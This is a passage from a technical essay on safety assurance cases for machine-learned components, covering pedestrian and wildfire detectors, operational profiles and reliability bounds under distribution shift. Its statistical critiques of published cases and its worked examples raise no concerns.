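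| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets every requirement, but whether it meets the last one depends on which limit applies. Their list of requirements allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, while the test report allows them in 3%. The result was 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit.

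The detection rate in the first row also depends on how common pedestrians are, because Borg and colleagues divide the number of correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian. The network alone detects 99.9% of pedestrians when only images with a pedestrian are counted. If half the images had contained no pedestrian, the same network would have scored about 50% and failed. Such a change in the share of images with pedestrians is label shift, and dividing by all images makes the model look worse than it is.

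The system uses an anomaly detector to guard against unfamiliar inputs. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data. In the tests within 80 metres, the detector rejected every geometric shape that the first network had mistaken for a person, which brought false detections below the limit.

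It also rejected people, adding 2,762 misses in the verification data, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 2,546 were images of a man. The construction worker is the only man in the verification data, so the published counts imply that the component missed him in about 9% of his images at that range. It missed the child and the businesswoman in under 1% of theirs. Borg and colleagues name children as the most troublesome group, but over 90% of the misses for the child occurred more than 80 metres away, which they treat as outside the ODD.

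The average of 3.2% is within the 7% limit because the worker appears in a third of the images. By the same calculation as in the fog example, the component would exceed the limit if construction workers were more than about three quarters of the pedestrians it encountered, as they might be beside roadworks. A separate robustness requirement is that the component must identify pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance, which is hard to reconcile with a 9% miss rate for one kind of clothing. The verification set has over 200,000 images but only three people, so it provides little evidence of how often other clothing would cause the same problem.

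Goals G6.7 and G6.8 are the claims that SMIRK monitors erroneous inputs and responds acceptably. When SMIRK detects an anomaly, it leaves the driver in control and does not brake. Once it has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it in later images. This is reasonable if the object is a traffic cone, but if it is a construction worker, the effect is the same as missing a pedestrian, which is the other hazard in the analysis.

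The anomaly detector also does little to check the context element that describes the ODD. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But this version could not tell the shapes from pedestrians, so they switched to the area around the detected person. The detector now runs only after the first network has found a pedestrian, so it receives no input if fog hides the pedestrian completely.

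Tests of the whole system used 25 scenarios with pedestrians, selected so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK began braking immediately in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres ahead, and in one of them the car had barely slowed from 16 metres per second when it hit the pedestrian. The selection method ignores how common each scenario is, so these results don't estimate how often SMIRK would fail to prevent a collision. The construction worker appeared in four scenarios, too few to reveal a problem that affects 9% of images.

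### Simulated roads and real roads

Goal G1.1 refers to the ODD, whose description mentions asphalt, gravel and fields but not a simulator. A reader who saw only these elements could take G1.1 as a claim about real country roads. Borg and colleagues rule this out in the accompanying text by stating that SMIRK must never be used in a real vehicle.

The argument does contain a related goal, G5.6, which claims that the test platform is representative of the operational platform. The evidence is a log of the verification work. Since SMIRK operates in the same simulator that produced its test data, the goal is true almost by construction. If another team installed SMIRK in a car, they could keep the wording of G5.6, but the log would no longer support it. They would need to compare the model's errors on simulated and filmed pedestrians.

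Borg and colleagues give several reasons to expect a difference between simulation and the real world. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenes have barely any natural variation, so the training data contains few objects other than pedestrians. All the pedestrians return the same radar signal, and so do all the shapes. In earlier work, very similar test scenarios gave considerably different results in two simulators. They have not systematically analysed which parts of the argument would carry over to a real vehicle, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change most.

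The GSN argument therefore omits the premise that simulated images resemble real ones, although this premise is discussed openly elsewhere. Under Graydon's rule for context elements, the argument could have defined the ODD as "the conditions listed in {document}, as simulated in ESI Pro-SiVIC", which would have limited G1.1 to what the tests can support.

The labels are less questionable because the simulator records which pixels belong to a pedestrian. But Borg and colleagues show an image in which one stray pixel probably made the ground-truth box much too large, so a good detection counted as an error.

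### Wildfire alerts from orbit

Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, use images of real places. Their system has eight small satellites, each with a neural network that marks burning areas in its images. Each satellite then sends a short text alert to the ground, which is much faster than sending the images. The system is intended for the US state of Oregon. They had not yet put the network on a satellite when they published the safety case.

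The two hazards are that the emergency services miss a fire and that they respond to a fire that does not exist. The requirements on the network include these:

- It identifies 95% of real fires above a certain intensity.
- It reports a fire in a frame that contains none at most 52 times per month.
- It meets its performance requirements across a table of land types, fire sizes, cloud cover, times of day and seasons.

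Context element C1.1 defines the system and its operating context. Assumption A1.1 is again that the system's safety requirements are correct. Goal G3.3 is the claim that the data satisfy the data requirements, which cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. G5.9 is the claim that the verification data are sufficient.

The limit of 52 shows how a premise about frequency can fall under A1.1. It comes from FIRMS, a NASA service that reports about 5,000 wildfires a month in the United States, about 52 of them falsely. Hawkins and colleagues treat this national figure as indicative of the performance needed in Oregon, which covers less than 3% of the country. If false alerts were spread evenly by area, FIRMS would produce one or two a month there, and a system that produced 52 would be far worse than the service it is supposed to match. Under A1.1, only the safety case for the whole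 system has to justify the figure.

### How rare fires are

Hawkins and colleagues found that the available images had far more pixels without fire than with it, so they added more images with fire to the development data. This introduces label shift, as does balancing the road signs in AMLAS.

They do not report how common fires are in the test data or will be in operation. To estimate how much data the satellites must send, they suppose that half of all frames contain a fire, but this figure is only illustrative and does not appear in the safety argument.

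The missing figure affects the main result for missed fires. The network missed the fire in 8 of 1,000 test tiles (small square sections of an image), and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that it identified 99.2% of fires. That follows only if every tile contained a fire. If 500 did, the network found 98.4% of fires, and if fewer than 160 did, it found less than the required 95%. SMIRK's detection rate has the same error, but in the wildfire case it makes the result look better.

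The same 1,000 tiles produced no false alerts. With no failures in 1,000 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A satellite frame covers about 1,400 tiles, and the network processes one frame every five seconds. At 0.3% per tile, nearly every frame would contain a false alert, and the satellites would use up the monthly allowance of 52 false alerts in less than five minutes over Oregon. The true rate may be much lower, but 1,000 tiles are far too few to show it.

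The definition of a false alert is also lenient. Hawkins and colleagues count one only if the network's map of the fire-free area has an intersection over union below 0.99 with the correct map. In a tile of 48 by 48 pixels with no fire, the network can therefore mark 23 pixels as burning without this counting as a false alert. At 30 metres per pixel, those pixels cover about two hectares, while the smallest fire the system is supposed to detect would fill a single pixel.

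A later test used images from Landsat 8, an Earth-observation satellite, to simulate passes over Oregon. The network made 921 separate detections, almost a fifth of the monthly FIRMS total for the whole country. The simulated passes therefore probably contained much more fire than ordinary ones, although one wildfire can appear as several detections.

Hawkins and colleagues counted 0, 27 or 96 of the detections as false, depending on how strictly they judged ambiguous cases. They conclude that the network met the limit of 52 under the two more lenient standards and "marginally missed" it under the strictest. But the limit is for a month, and they describe the detections as coming from "the pass". If 27 false detections come from one pass, and each is in a different frame, a second pass like it in the same month would bring the total to 54, which is over the limit.

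An ordinary pass with fewer fires might have fewer false detections or just as many, depending on what causes them. If the network mistakes the smouldering edge of a real fire for a separate fire, false alerts will become less common as fires do. If it mistakes hot buildings for fires, it will repeat the mistake on every pass, and a larger share of its alerts will be false. Hawkins and colleagues would need to report these two kinds of error separately to predict the number of false alerts in an ordinary month.

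### Season and region

The labelled data are Landsat 8 images of South America from 2018. For the development and internal test data, Hawkins and colleagues selected areas including parts of Chile and Argentina, partly because those parts have temperate rainforest. They also used unlabelled images of Oregon for an internal test. They argue that the data include images from throughout the year because the satellite returns to the same place every 16 days.

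This is some evidence that every season is present, as required for completeness. It does not show that the network performs equally well in each season, or that 2018 was a typical year for fires. The verification team varied the land type, fire size and cloud cover but did not choose images by season. The argument thus includes a requirement to work in all four seasons but no separate test result for each.

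The evidence on region is stronger. For verification, a team from another organisation chose one area to represent each land type: New Zealand for temperate rainforest, North Dakota for farmland, Greater Tokyo for cities, southern New England for industry and the Canadian prairie for grassland. None of these is in Oregon, so the test covers land types but not the intended region itself. It still gave the most useful result in the case. Every urban image failed, with many false detections. Only one other image failed, because the marked area was too far from the fire.

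Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the network is unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should record this as a limitation of use. If someone enforces this restriction, the argument doesn't need a premise about how much of the operating region is urban. But satellites passing over Oregon will photograph its cities, so the satellites or the ground station must discard alerts from those cities. Whichever does this also needs a rule for suburbs at the edge of a forest, where a missed fire could do great harm.

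The scope also excludes fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres, fires of low intensity and fires at night. Wildfires usually start small, so a network that meets its 95% requirement can still miss many fires in their first hours, when a warning would be most valuable.

### Who labelled the fires

An algorithm labelled the fires in the South American images by applying a set of conditions to seven bands of the satellite data, and nobody corrected the labels by hand. Hawkins and colleagues warn that the algorithm may have labelled intense heat in cities as fire. They compared some labels with the visible images, found a small amount of error and judged it acceptable for a dataset of this size. They use this comparison as evidence that the labels are accurate, which G3.3 covers.

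The labelling errors matter more than the same number of scattered errors would, because they are concentrated at factories. A network trained on these labels may have learned to classify a hot factory as a fire. When Hawkins and colleagues tested the network on tiles from the same dataset, a false alert at a factory would have counted as correct if the labelling algorithm had made the same mistake. This may help explain why the internal test found no false alerts while the Tokyo images, which a different team had collected, produced so many. Hawkins and colleagues do not test this explanation.

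They had planned to use FIRMS as the reference for the Oregon passes, but it relies on images from another satellite taken at a different time, and a fire can spread or go out in between. They inspected the Oregon images by eye instead. Active fire appears bright blue in the bands they used, and they had to decide whether duller blue patches were also burning. The number of false detections ranged from 0 to 96 depending only on which of three standards they applied to these patches.

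The effect is like that of concept shift. The argument here depends on the premise that the test labels reflect what the fire service would count as a fire. Hawkins and colleagues could support this premise by asking firefighters to judge the ambiguous patches, or by comparing those patches with reports from the ground.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single operating environment to compare with its test data. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, define it as a model created without explicit consideration of the system in which people will use it. They outline a safety case made up of four connected GSN arguments:

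- an ethics argument, which weighs safety against other principles
- a system argument, which covers the hazards and controls of the product or service that contains the model
- an argument for models with a specific purpose, based on AMLAS
- an argument for general-purpose models, with evidence from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour

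The outline connects whole arguments rather than individual goals, so it does not determine which element should hold the premise that evaluation inputs resemble those in deployment. It does suggest who could support that premise. A developer who tests a model on medical questions knows the distribution of those questions, but not what doctors at a particular hospital will ask. The hospital can find that out, and its knowledge belongs in the system argument. Comparing the two sets of questions requires information from both the developer and the hospital, and each new user of the model must repeat the comparison.

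Habli and colleagues criticise earlier safety cases for advanced models because those cases consider the model's capabilities in isolation from any deployment environment. Their example is a model that could help a non-expert develop a biological weapon. In their view, the model cannot cause this harm alone, because the harm also requires a person with hostile intent and the necessary resources.

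*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have built several templates for such cases, including a "cyber inability argument", which infers from a model's failure at test tasks that it could not carry out dangerous ones. This inference needs a different premise from the one used for a stop-sign detector. An attacker tries many inputs and keeps those that work, whereas fog occurs regardless of the detector's weaknesses, so test inputs that match the average user's would not be enough. The argument must include reasons to believe that no attacker will get much better results from the model than the evaluators did.

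### Premises, elements and evidence

| Case | Premise | Place in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Operation stays within the ODD | Context | A description only |
| SMIRK | The data cover every kind of pedestrian in the ODD | Supported goals G3.4 and G3.5 | Code reviews, inspection, automated checks |
| SMIRK | Kinds of pedestrian are in suitable proportions | Supported goal G3.7 | Swedish accident figures, matched only by the combined data |
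| SMIRK | Simulated images resemble real ones | Not stated | None; the authors forbid use in real vehicles |
| Wildfire | Operation stays within the defined conditions | Context C1.1 | A description only |
| Wildfire | A national count of false alerts is a suitable limit for Oregon | Assumption A1.1 | FIRMS averages for the whole United States |
| Wildfire | The data cover the land types and seasons | Supported goals G3.3 and G5.9 | Data review; test images by land type but not by season |
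| Wildfire | Labels match what counts as a fire in use | Supported goal G3.3 | Visual checks of automatic labels |
| Wildfire | Fires are as common in operation as in the tests | Not stated | None |
| General-purpose model | Evaluation inputs resemble those in deployment | Not determined by the outline | Depends on each deployment |

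## Estimating the operational profile instead of assuming it

The wildfire argument contains no figure for how common fires will be in operation, and the SMIRK argument contains none for how often pedestrians cross the road at each speed. Both teams could have estimated these frequencies from data and put the estimates in a goal. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for doing this with classifiers and provides templates for the argument. The method builds on a model presented a few months earlier in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021).

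### From cells to a failure rate

The method estimates the probability of misclassification per input. Let Op(x) be the density of input x in operation, and let e(x) be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Then

λ = ∫ Op(x) · e(x) dx

This weights errors by how often they come up in use, as Burton and Herd's safety contract does. Nobody can calculate the integral directly, because that would take the correct label of every possible input. Developers instead approximate it in four steps:

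1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label.
2. Estimate the probability pᵢ that an input in operation falls in cell i.
3. Estimate the probability λᵢ that the classifier is wrong on an input from cell i.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the products: λ = Σ pᵢ · λᵢ

For the second step, developers can use kernel density estimation. They place a small smooth bump over each recorded input and add the bumps, so the density is high where many recorded inputs lie close together. A cell with no recorded inputs still gets some probability if neighbouring cells contain them.

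The third step uses robustness tests. Developers take an example with a known label, generate many slight variations of it within the cell, and count the errors. Zhao and colleagues measure robustness against the correct label because an ordinary robustness test checks only whether the output stays the same. A classifier that labels every variation of a stop sign "speed limit" would pass an ordinary test, although it is wrong throughout the cell.

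Developers can run as many tests in a rare cell as they like, because the weights in the fourth step restore the proportions. This removes a conflict that Burton did not resolve, between tests designed to find faults and tests that resemble ordinary operation.

### A three-cell example

Suppose that a classifier has only three cells and may be wrong on at most 0.5% of inputs. All figures are invented.

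| Cell | Estimated share | Failure rate | Contribution | Contribution if 0.1 moves from cell 1 to cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| All | 1.0 | | 0.37% | 0.56% |

The classifier meets its requirement with the estimated shares, but not if cell 3 makes up 20% of inputs instead of 10%, even though the failure rate in each cell is unchanged. Moving a share δ from cell i to cell j changes the overall failure rate by δ · (λⱼ − λᵢ), and here cell 3 has 20 times the failure rate of cell 1. The overall rate reaches the 0.5% limit when cell 3's share is about 17%.

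An author can rule out 17% only if the estimate of 10% came from enough data. If 10 of 100 independently recorded inputs were in cell 3, the 95% confidence interval for its share runs from about 5% to 18%. If cell 1's share changes to offset the change in cell 3's, the overall failure rate lies between 0.27% and 0.51%, so the top claim is not secure. With 100 of 1,000 inputs in cell 3, the upper end of the interval is 12%, which gives a failure rate of 0.41%. The point estimate is 0.37% in both cases, so a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell the weak evidence from the strong. The calculation that supports the top claim therefore has to include the uncertainty in the profile.

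The failure rates are uncertain too, which compounds the uncertainty in the shares. If the 2% in cell 3 came from 4 failures in 200 tests, the true rate could be as high as 5%. At 5%, the overall rate would be 0.67% with the estimated shares and nearly 1.2% if cell 3's share were 20%.

### What the sum depends on

The calculation has assumptions of its own:

- The recorded inputs come from the same kind of operation as the claim.
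- Each cell has one correct label, and the developers know it.
- Within a cell, the test inputs occur in the same proportions as inputs in use.
- The estimates for different cells are independent, which simplifies the overall margin of error.
- The profile and the classifier stay the same for as long as the claim is meant to hold.

The first is the most important, because more recordings from the wrong roads only make the wrong profile look more precise.

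To support the second, Zhao and colleagues choose the cell size from the distance between examples with different labels. In common image datasets these examples are some distance apart, so a small enough cell around one contains only its label. But a distance measured in a finite dataset does not rule out a closer pair on the road, such as two nearly identical frames in which a branch hides enough of a sign to change the label. The developers may also have the label wrong. If the correct label changes for cells containing 1% of all inputs, as when the law on stop boards changes, a classifier that was nearly always right there becomes nearly always wrong, and the overall failure rate rises by about one percentage point.

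The third assumption is the distributional premise applied within each cell. Suppose cell 3 is fog, and its 2% rate averages 1% in thin fog, which makes up 80% of the cell's test frames, and 6% in thick fog. If half the foggy frames on the road have thick fog, the rate in the cell is 3.5% and the overall rate is 0.52%. The classifier then fails its requirement even though the shares of all three cells are exactly right.

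Smaller cells reduce this problem, since nearby inputs are more likely to have similar failure rates. But they also make the profile harder to estimate, because most small cells contain no recorded inputs. Developers can estimate how common foggy frames are from weather records and a few weeks of footage, but no archive is large enough to do this for every slight variation of a foggy frame.

The shares cannot be exactly independent. They add up to one and usually come from the same recordings, so an overestimate in one cell means an underestimate elsewhere. An author can allow for this by resampling whole drives from the recordings and repeating the calculation for each resample.

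### The templates and their translation into GSN

Dong and colleagues draw their templates in Claims–Arguments–Evidence (CAE), a notation from the London consultancy Adelard. Most of CAE has a direct equivalent in GSN.

| CAE element | GSN equivalent |
|---|---|
| Claim | Goal |
| Argument, which explains how claims or evidence support a higher claim | Strategy |
| Evidence | Solution |
| Side-claim, which gives a reason why that step is valid | Sub-goal with evidence, or a claim in a confidence argument |

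Dong and colleagues put the assumptions of their model in side-claims. In GSN, these should be goals, which need supporting evidence. Someone translating the argument might make them GSN assumption elements instead, because they are called modelling assumptions. They would then need no evidence, and the distributional premise would again be assumed.

For a stop-sign classifier, a GSN version could have the top goal "The classifier is wrong on at most 0.5% of frames in operation" and the strategy "Argument by summing over cells". Four goals would support it:

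| Goal | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Each cell's share of frames in operation is within the interval given in {profile report} | Footage and weather records from the region; a check against later footage |
| The failure rate in each cell is below the limit given in {test report} | Test results for each cell |
| Each cell has one correct label, and the tests used it | Distances between differently labelled frames; a second set of annotators |
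| Within each cell, test frames occur in the same proportions as frames in use | A repeat of the calculation with smaller cells |

The first of these goals replaces the assumption "Frames in operation have the same distribution as frames in T". It does not mention the test set T, which may contain any mixture of cells. Under the 2011 method of Hawkins and colleagues, the goals about frames would go in the confidence argument and need the same evidence there.

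The evidence for the profile must show that the recordings come from the region, seasons and times of day in which the vehicles will drive. It must also include a test of the density estimate, which depends on the width of the bumps. If they are too narrow, cells between the recorded frames get almost no probability, and if they are too wide, some of the probability goes to frames that never occur. As a test, developers could estimate the profile from nine months of footage and predict how many frames of each kind will appear in the next three. The prediction may fail if those three months are winter, and the developers would want to know that before relying on the estimate. They should also report whether the overall failure rate changes when they make the cells smaller.

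### Too many dimensions and too little data

Dong and colleagues tested their model on synthetic and benchmark datasets, and in case studies with simulated underwater vehicles and physical ground vehicles. In a simulator, developers decide how often each condition occurs, so they can compare an estimated profile with the true one. With a physical vehicle, they can compare it only with further recordings, which may have the same gaps as the first ones. Success in the simulator therefore supports the estimation method, but not any particular profile of real sea or road conditions.

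Even with good recordings, images have too many dimensions for a direct estimate. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions. Dividing each pixel's range into "dark" and "light" produces 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Kernel density estimation does not need a recording in every cell, but it still needs far more data as dimensions are added. For smooth densities, its squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)), where n is the number of recorded inputs and d is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, matching the accuracy of 1,000 inputs in one dimension requires about 250 million inputs in ten dimensions.

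Zhao and colleagues reply that their model "easily uncovers the inherent difficulties" of assessing deep learning. They are right that ordinary testing does not avoid the problem, because a developer who reports a plain test score also uses a profile, the proportions of the test set, without defending it. But their reply doesn't give someone writing a safety argument a better estimate of the profile to put in the goal.

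A more practical approach is to reduce the number of dimensions. Dong and colleagues use a neural network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, then estimate the density of those lists, which takes much less data. However, the compression may discard the details that cause errors. If two frames have nearly the same compressed form but the classifier fails only on the foggier one, the estimated profile does not distinguish between them. A safety argument that uses this method therefore needs evidence that frames with similar compressed forms also have similar failure rates.

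If the profile changes after deployment, developers can put the new shares into the sum and keep the old failure rates, as with the separate miss rates for fog and clear weather.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a way to avoid forecasting the mix of conditions. The method links hazards to conditions that sensors can measure, such as fog, low light and wet surfaces, and uses the measurements to calculate a confidence score while the system is running. In the three-cell example, a vehicle that detects it is in cell 3 could slow down because the failure rate there is 2%, however often it enters that cell. The argument would then need evidence that the sensors can detect the cell and that slowing down makes the errors harmless.

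### Bounds when the profiles differ

An author who cannot estimate a profile precisely may still be able to bound the error. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate what can be concluded from a successful test when its mix of demands differs from the mix in use. They consider protection systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. Each such event is a demand on the system, and different kinds of event form different demand classes.

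The functional safety standard IEC 61508 gives a formula for such tests and lists the distributional premise first among its assumptions. If the test and operational distributions are equal and a system passes N independent tests without a failure, then with confidence 1 − α its probability of failure per demand is at most about

ln(1/α) / N

If a system handles N test demands without failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of failure per demand is roughly 3/N. Bishop and Povyakalo mention the protection system at the Sizewell B power station in England, which was tested with 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands.

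To drop the assumption of equal distributions, let nᵢ be the number of tests in class i, pᵢ the class's share of demands in operation, and qᵢ its unknown failure probability. The chance of no failures in all the tests is at most exp(−Σ nᵢqᵢ). The test results therefore rule out, at the chosen confidence, any set of failure probabilities for which Σ nᵢqᵢ exceeds ln(1/α). Among those that remain, the worst case for operation puts all the failures in the class that is most common in use relative to its number of tests. This gives the bound

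maxᵢ (pᵢ / nᵢ) · ln(1/α)

This bound is max(pᵢ / p̂ᵢ) times the bound for matching profiles, where p̂ᵢ is class i's share of the tests.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, with only six tests in class 3. When the test profile matches the operational profile, the 95% bound is 0.001. They then raise class 3 from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%. The formula gives a bound of 0.051, and an exact calculation gives 0.040, which is 40 times the original figure. The bound rises because six passed tests provide very little evidence about a class that now makes up a tenth of all demands.

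Developers can compensate by running more tests in advance. If a class's share could be higher than expected by Δp, they add N · Δp tests in that class, or 300 in this example. Adding them only to class 3 limits the worst case to 2.3 times the original bound, because class 1, with 234 tests, would then be the weakest. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes, 1,500 in total, preserves the bound of 0.001 for any profile in which no class exceeds its expected share by more than 0.1.

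With these extra tests, the author's goal only has to claim that no class will exceed a stated share in operation, rather than that the test data match the operational profile. Weather records may be enough to show that fog will never affect more than 30% of frames in a region, even if they cannot show whether the figure will be 10% or 20%.

With five classes and no information about the operational profile, each class needs about 4,600 failure-free tests for 99% confidence in a bound of 0.001, or 23,000 tests in total. If the test and operational profiles match, 4,600 tests are enough. A million small cells would need 4.6 billion. The method therefore suits a few broad classes, and an author must also argue that the tests within each class are representative.

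The formula requires tests without failures, so it does not apply to a detector that misses 3.8% of signs. Reactor software can meet this requirement because engineers correct it after any failure and restart the tests. For a learned component, an author could apply the formula to a rarer event, such as a collision in a test of the whole vehicle. If failures have occurred, the author can calculate an upper confidence limit for each class and weight it by the largest plausible share of that class, adjusting the limits because several must hold at once.

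An older method, from Bishop's (2002) *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, adjusts a reliability bound according to how often each segment of code runs under the new profile. This works poorly for most neural networks because they perform the same operations on a foggy frame as on a clear one, so a change in the weather does not change how often any segment runs.

The formula also assumes that tests are independent, but neighbouring frames from one approach to a stop sign are not. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses this with conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor considers every prior belief consistent with the evidence and reports the most pessimistic result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025)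 uses the same approach to calculate the chance that software will handle future demands successfully. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* lists representative test cases and a perfect check for failures as assumptions of statistical testing. The wildfire labels would not provide such a check, because they may have counted hot factories as fires.

### An interval in the top claim

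*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies operational profiles to language models, which developers mostly evaluate on benchmarks. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extend that method to systems of several models and include uncertainty about the operational profile in the final estimate.

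Tunctürk and colleagues use the example of a system that reads a web page about a chemical and lists its official hazard statements. Three language models read the page separately and vote on each statement. Each model was tested on nine substances, ten times each. They set the share of substances with one hazard statement at 20% and the share with more than one at 80%, and estimated that the voting system's failure probability was between 3.6% and 6.2%. When they let the 20% share vary from 5% to 35%, the range widened to 3.8 percentage points, from about 2.9% to 6.7%.

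Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that, for this illustrative interval, the evidence about the models limits the result more than the evidence about usage. The small number of substances strengthens that conclusion, because ten runs on the same substance are not ten independent tests. When they counted substances instead of runs, the range widened to 4.8%–40.7%, even with the shares fixed. The finding may not apply to other systems. Here, no change in the profile could raise the upper end of the illustrative interval above 6.9%, the figure for the harder class. In the three-cell example, a change in the profile could raise the failure rate from 0.37% to as much as 2%.

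They also give a formula for estimating the shares from a usage log. If m of M logged demands belong to a class, the estimate of its share lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s determines how much weight the assessor's prior belief receives. With s = 2 and 10 of 100 demands in cell 3, the range is 9.8% to 11.8%. This is much narrower than the confidence interval of 5% to 18%, because it shows how far the average estimate depends on the prior and leaves out the chance variation in a small log. An author who used 11.8% as the highest plausible share would calculate an overall failure rate of 0.40% and conclude that the classifier meets its 0.5% limit. With the confidence interval, the figure is 0.51%.

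Tunctürk and colleagues chose the shares themselves in their experiment, so they did not use the formula. They could not have sorted a usage log into their two classes anyway, since the number of hazard statements is part of the answer the system must find. They suggest using something visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule. The same difficulty arises on the road. An operator can count foggy frames with a moisture sensor, but to count frames with a partly hidden stop sign, someone first has to find the signs that the detector missed.

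## Bounding the effect of use outside the tested scope

An operational profile needs the share of uses that falls under each condition affecting the failure rate. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) work with only the share of uses outside the tests' intended scope. They count all of these uses as failures and add their share to the failure rate from testing.

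### A scope as a population

The target application scope of a model is the setting that its developers built and tested it for. Kläs and colleagues treat the term as another name for the ODD, but the earlier *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (Kläs, 2018) defines it more strictly, as a statistical population with limits in time, place and kind. One example is all valid traffic signs in Germany as passenger cars perceived them in 2016. Scope compliance is the likelihood that the model's current input belongs to this population.

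Test data can represent a population because a large random sample reproduces the population's mix of members. They cannot represent a list of conditions in this way, because a list has no definite mix to reproduce.

Kläs and colleagues use the example of a component that decides whether an image contains a stop sign, and its scope is "public streets in Germany". A violation occurs if the component misses a sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The target is a violation rate below 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. All the figures are illustrative.

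### The probability model

Let a use be one image with a stop sign in it. Let q be the share of uses outside the scope, r the failure rate inside it and r_out the failure rate outside it. Every use is either inside or outside, so

failure rate = r · (1 − q) + r_out · q

If q is zero, only r matters. With 100,000 test images, the component meets the target if it misses fewer than 149 signs. An observed rate of 0.2% would be too high, because the upper confidence limit has to be below the target.

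Nobody can test r_out representatively, since there are infinitely many possible inputs outside the scope. Kläs and colleagues therefore set it to 1, the worst case:

failure rate ≤ r · (1 − q) + q

They put q at 0.05%, which leaves about 0.15% for r. They also let q grow with time, because sign designs, buildings and vehicles change.

Warnings reduce the violation rate. If a is the share of in-scope failures that trigger a warning, and b is the share of out-of-scope uses that do, then

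violation rate ≤ r · (1 − q) · (1 − a) + q · (1 − b)

Kläs and colleagues write the first term as r · (1 − q − a), which is slightly too low. In their example the difference is less than one in a million. Their version also requires a to be at most 1 − q, since otherwise more failures in the test would lower the bound.

To estimate a, they suppose that the component warns about 85 of roughly 200 failures in the test. That is 42.5%, but they can claim only about 30% with 99.99% confidence. For b, they suppose that half of the out-of-scope uses occur outside Germany and that satellite positioning detects 99% of those, so b is 49.5%.

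They recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs only as a last line of defence, and do not count any benefit from them in the calculation. Developers have no representative sample of inputs from outside the scope, so they can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm but not what proportion of out-of-scope inputs it detects.

Wrong labels raise the bound because the test does not count a failure when the component misses a sign that the annotators also overlooked. Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a failure, so they add the share of wrong labels, w, to the failure rate from the test. The table gives the resulting limits on the test failure rate.

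| The argument includes | Limit if all labels are right | Limit if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also 0.05% of uses outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also warnings for 30% of in-scope failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also warnings for 49.5% of out-of-scope uses | 0.25% | 0.15% |

A label error rate of 0.1% sounds small, but in the second row it uses up two thirds of the allowance.

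A poster from the same year, *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022), changed how label errors enter the formula. It adds w · (1 − q) without any reduction for warnings, which lowers the last limit in the table from 0.15% to about 0.11%. The change is sensible because developers measure *a* on failures that the test recognised and do not know whether the warnings also catch the hidden ones.

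### The claims in the argument

The numerical target is one of two branches in the argument. The other claims that developers have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning they kept improving safety until further measures would cost too much for the safety they added. This may still leave a component too dangerous to use, so the argument also needs a fixed limit.

Each claim in the numerical branch would be a goal in GSN, although Kläs and colleagues did not draw the argument in that notation. The table lists the evidence they suggested along with other obvious candidates.

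| Claim | Term | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The component's target follows from the system's target | 0.2% | Fault tree analysis |
| The scope is appropriately defined | – | Review of the specification |
| The estimated share of uses outside the scope is dependable | q | Fleet data, expert judgement |
| The developers tested correctly and analysed the results at the stated confidence | r | Test report |
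| The test data are new to the component | r | Records of the training data |
| The test data represent the scope | r | Sampling plan |
| The estimated share of wrong labels is dependable | w | Agreement between annotators |
| The estimated share of failures with a warning is dependable | a | Warnings during the test |
| The estimated share of out-of-scope uses with a warning is dependable | b | Location data, expert judgement |

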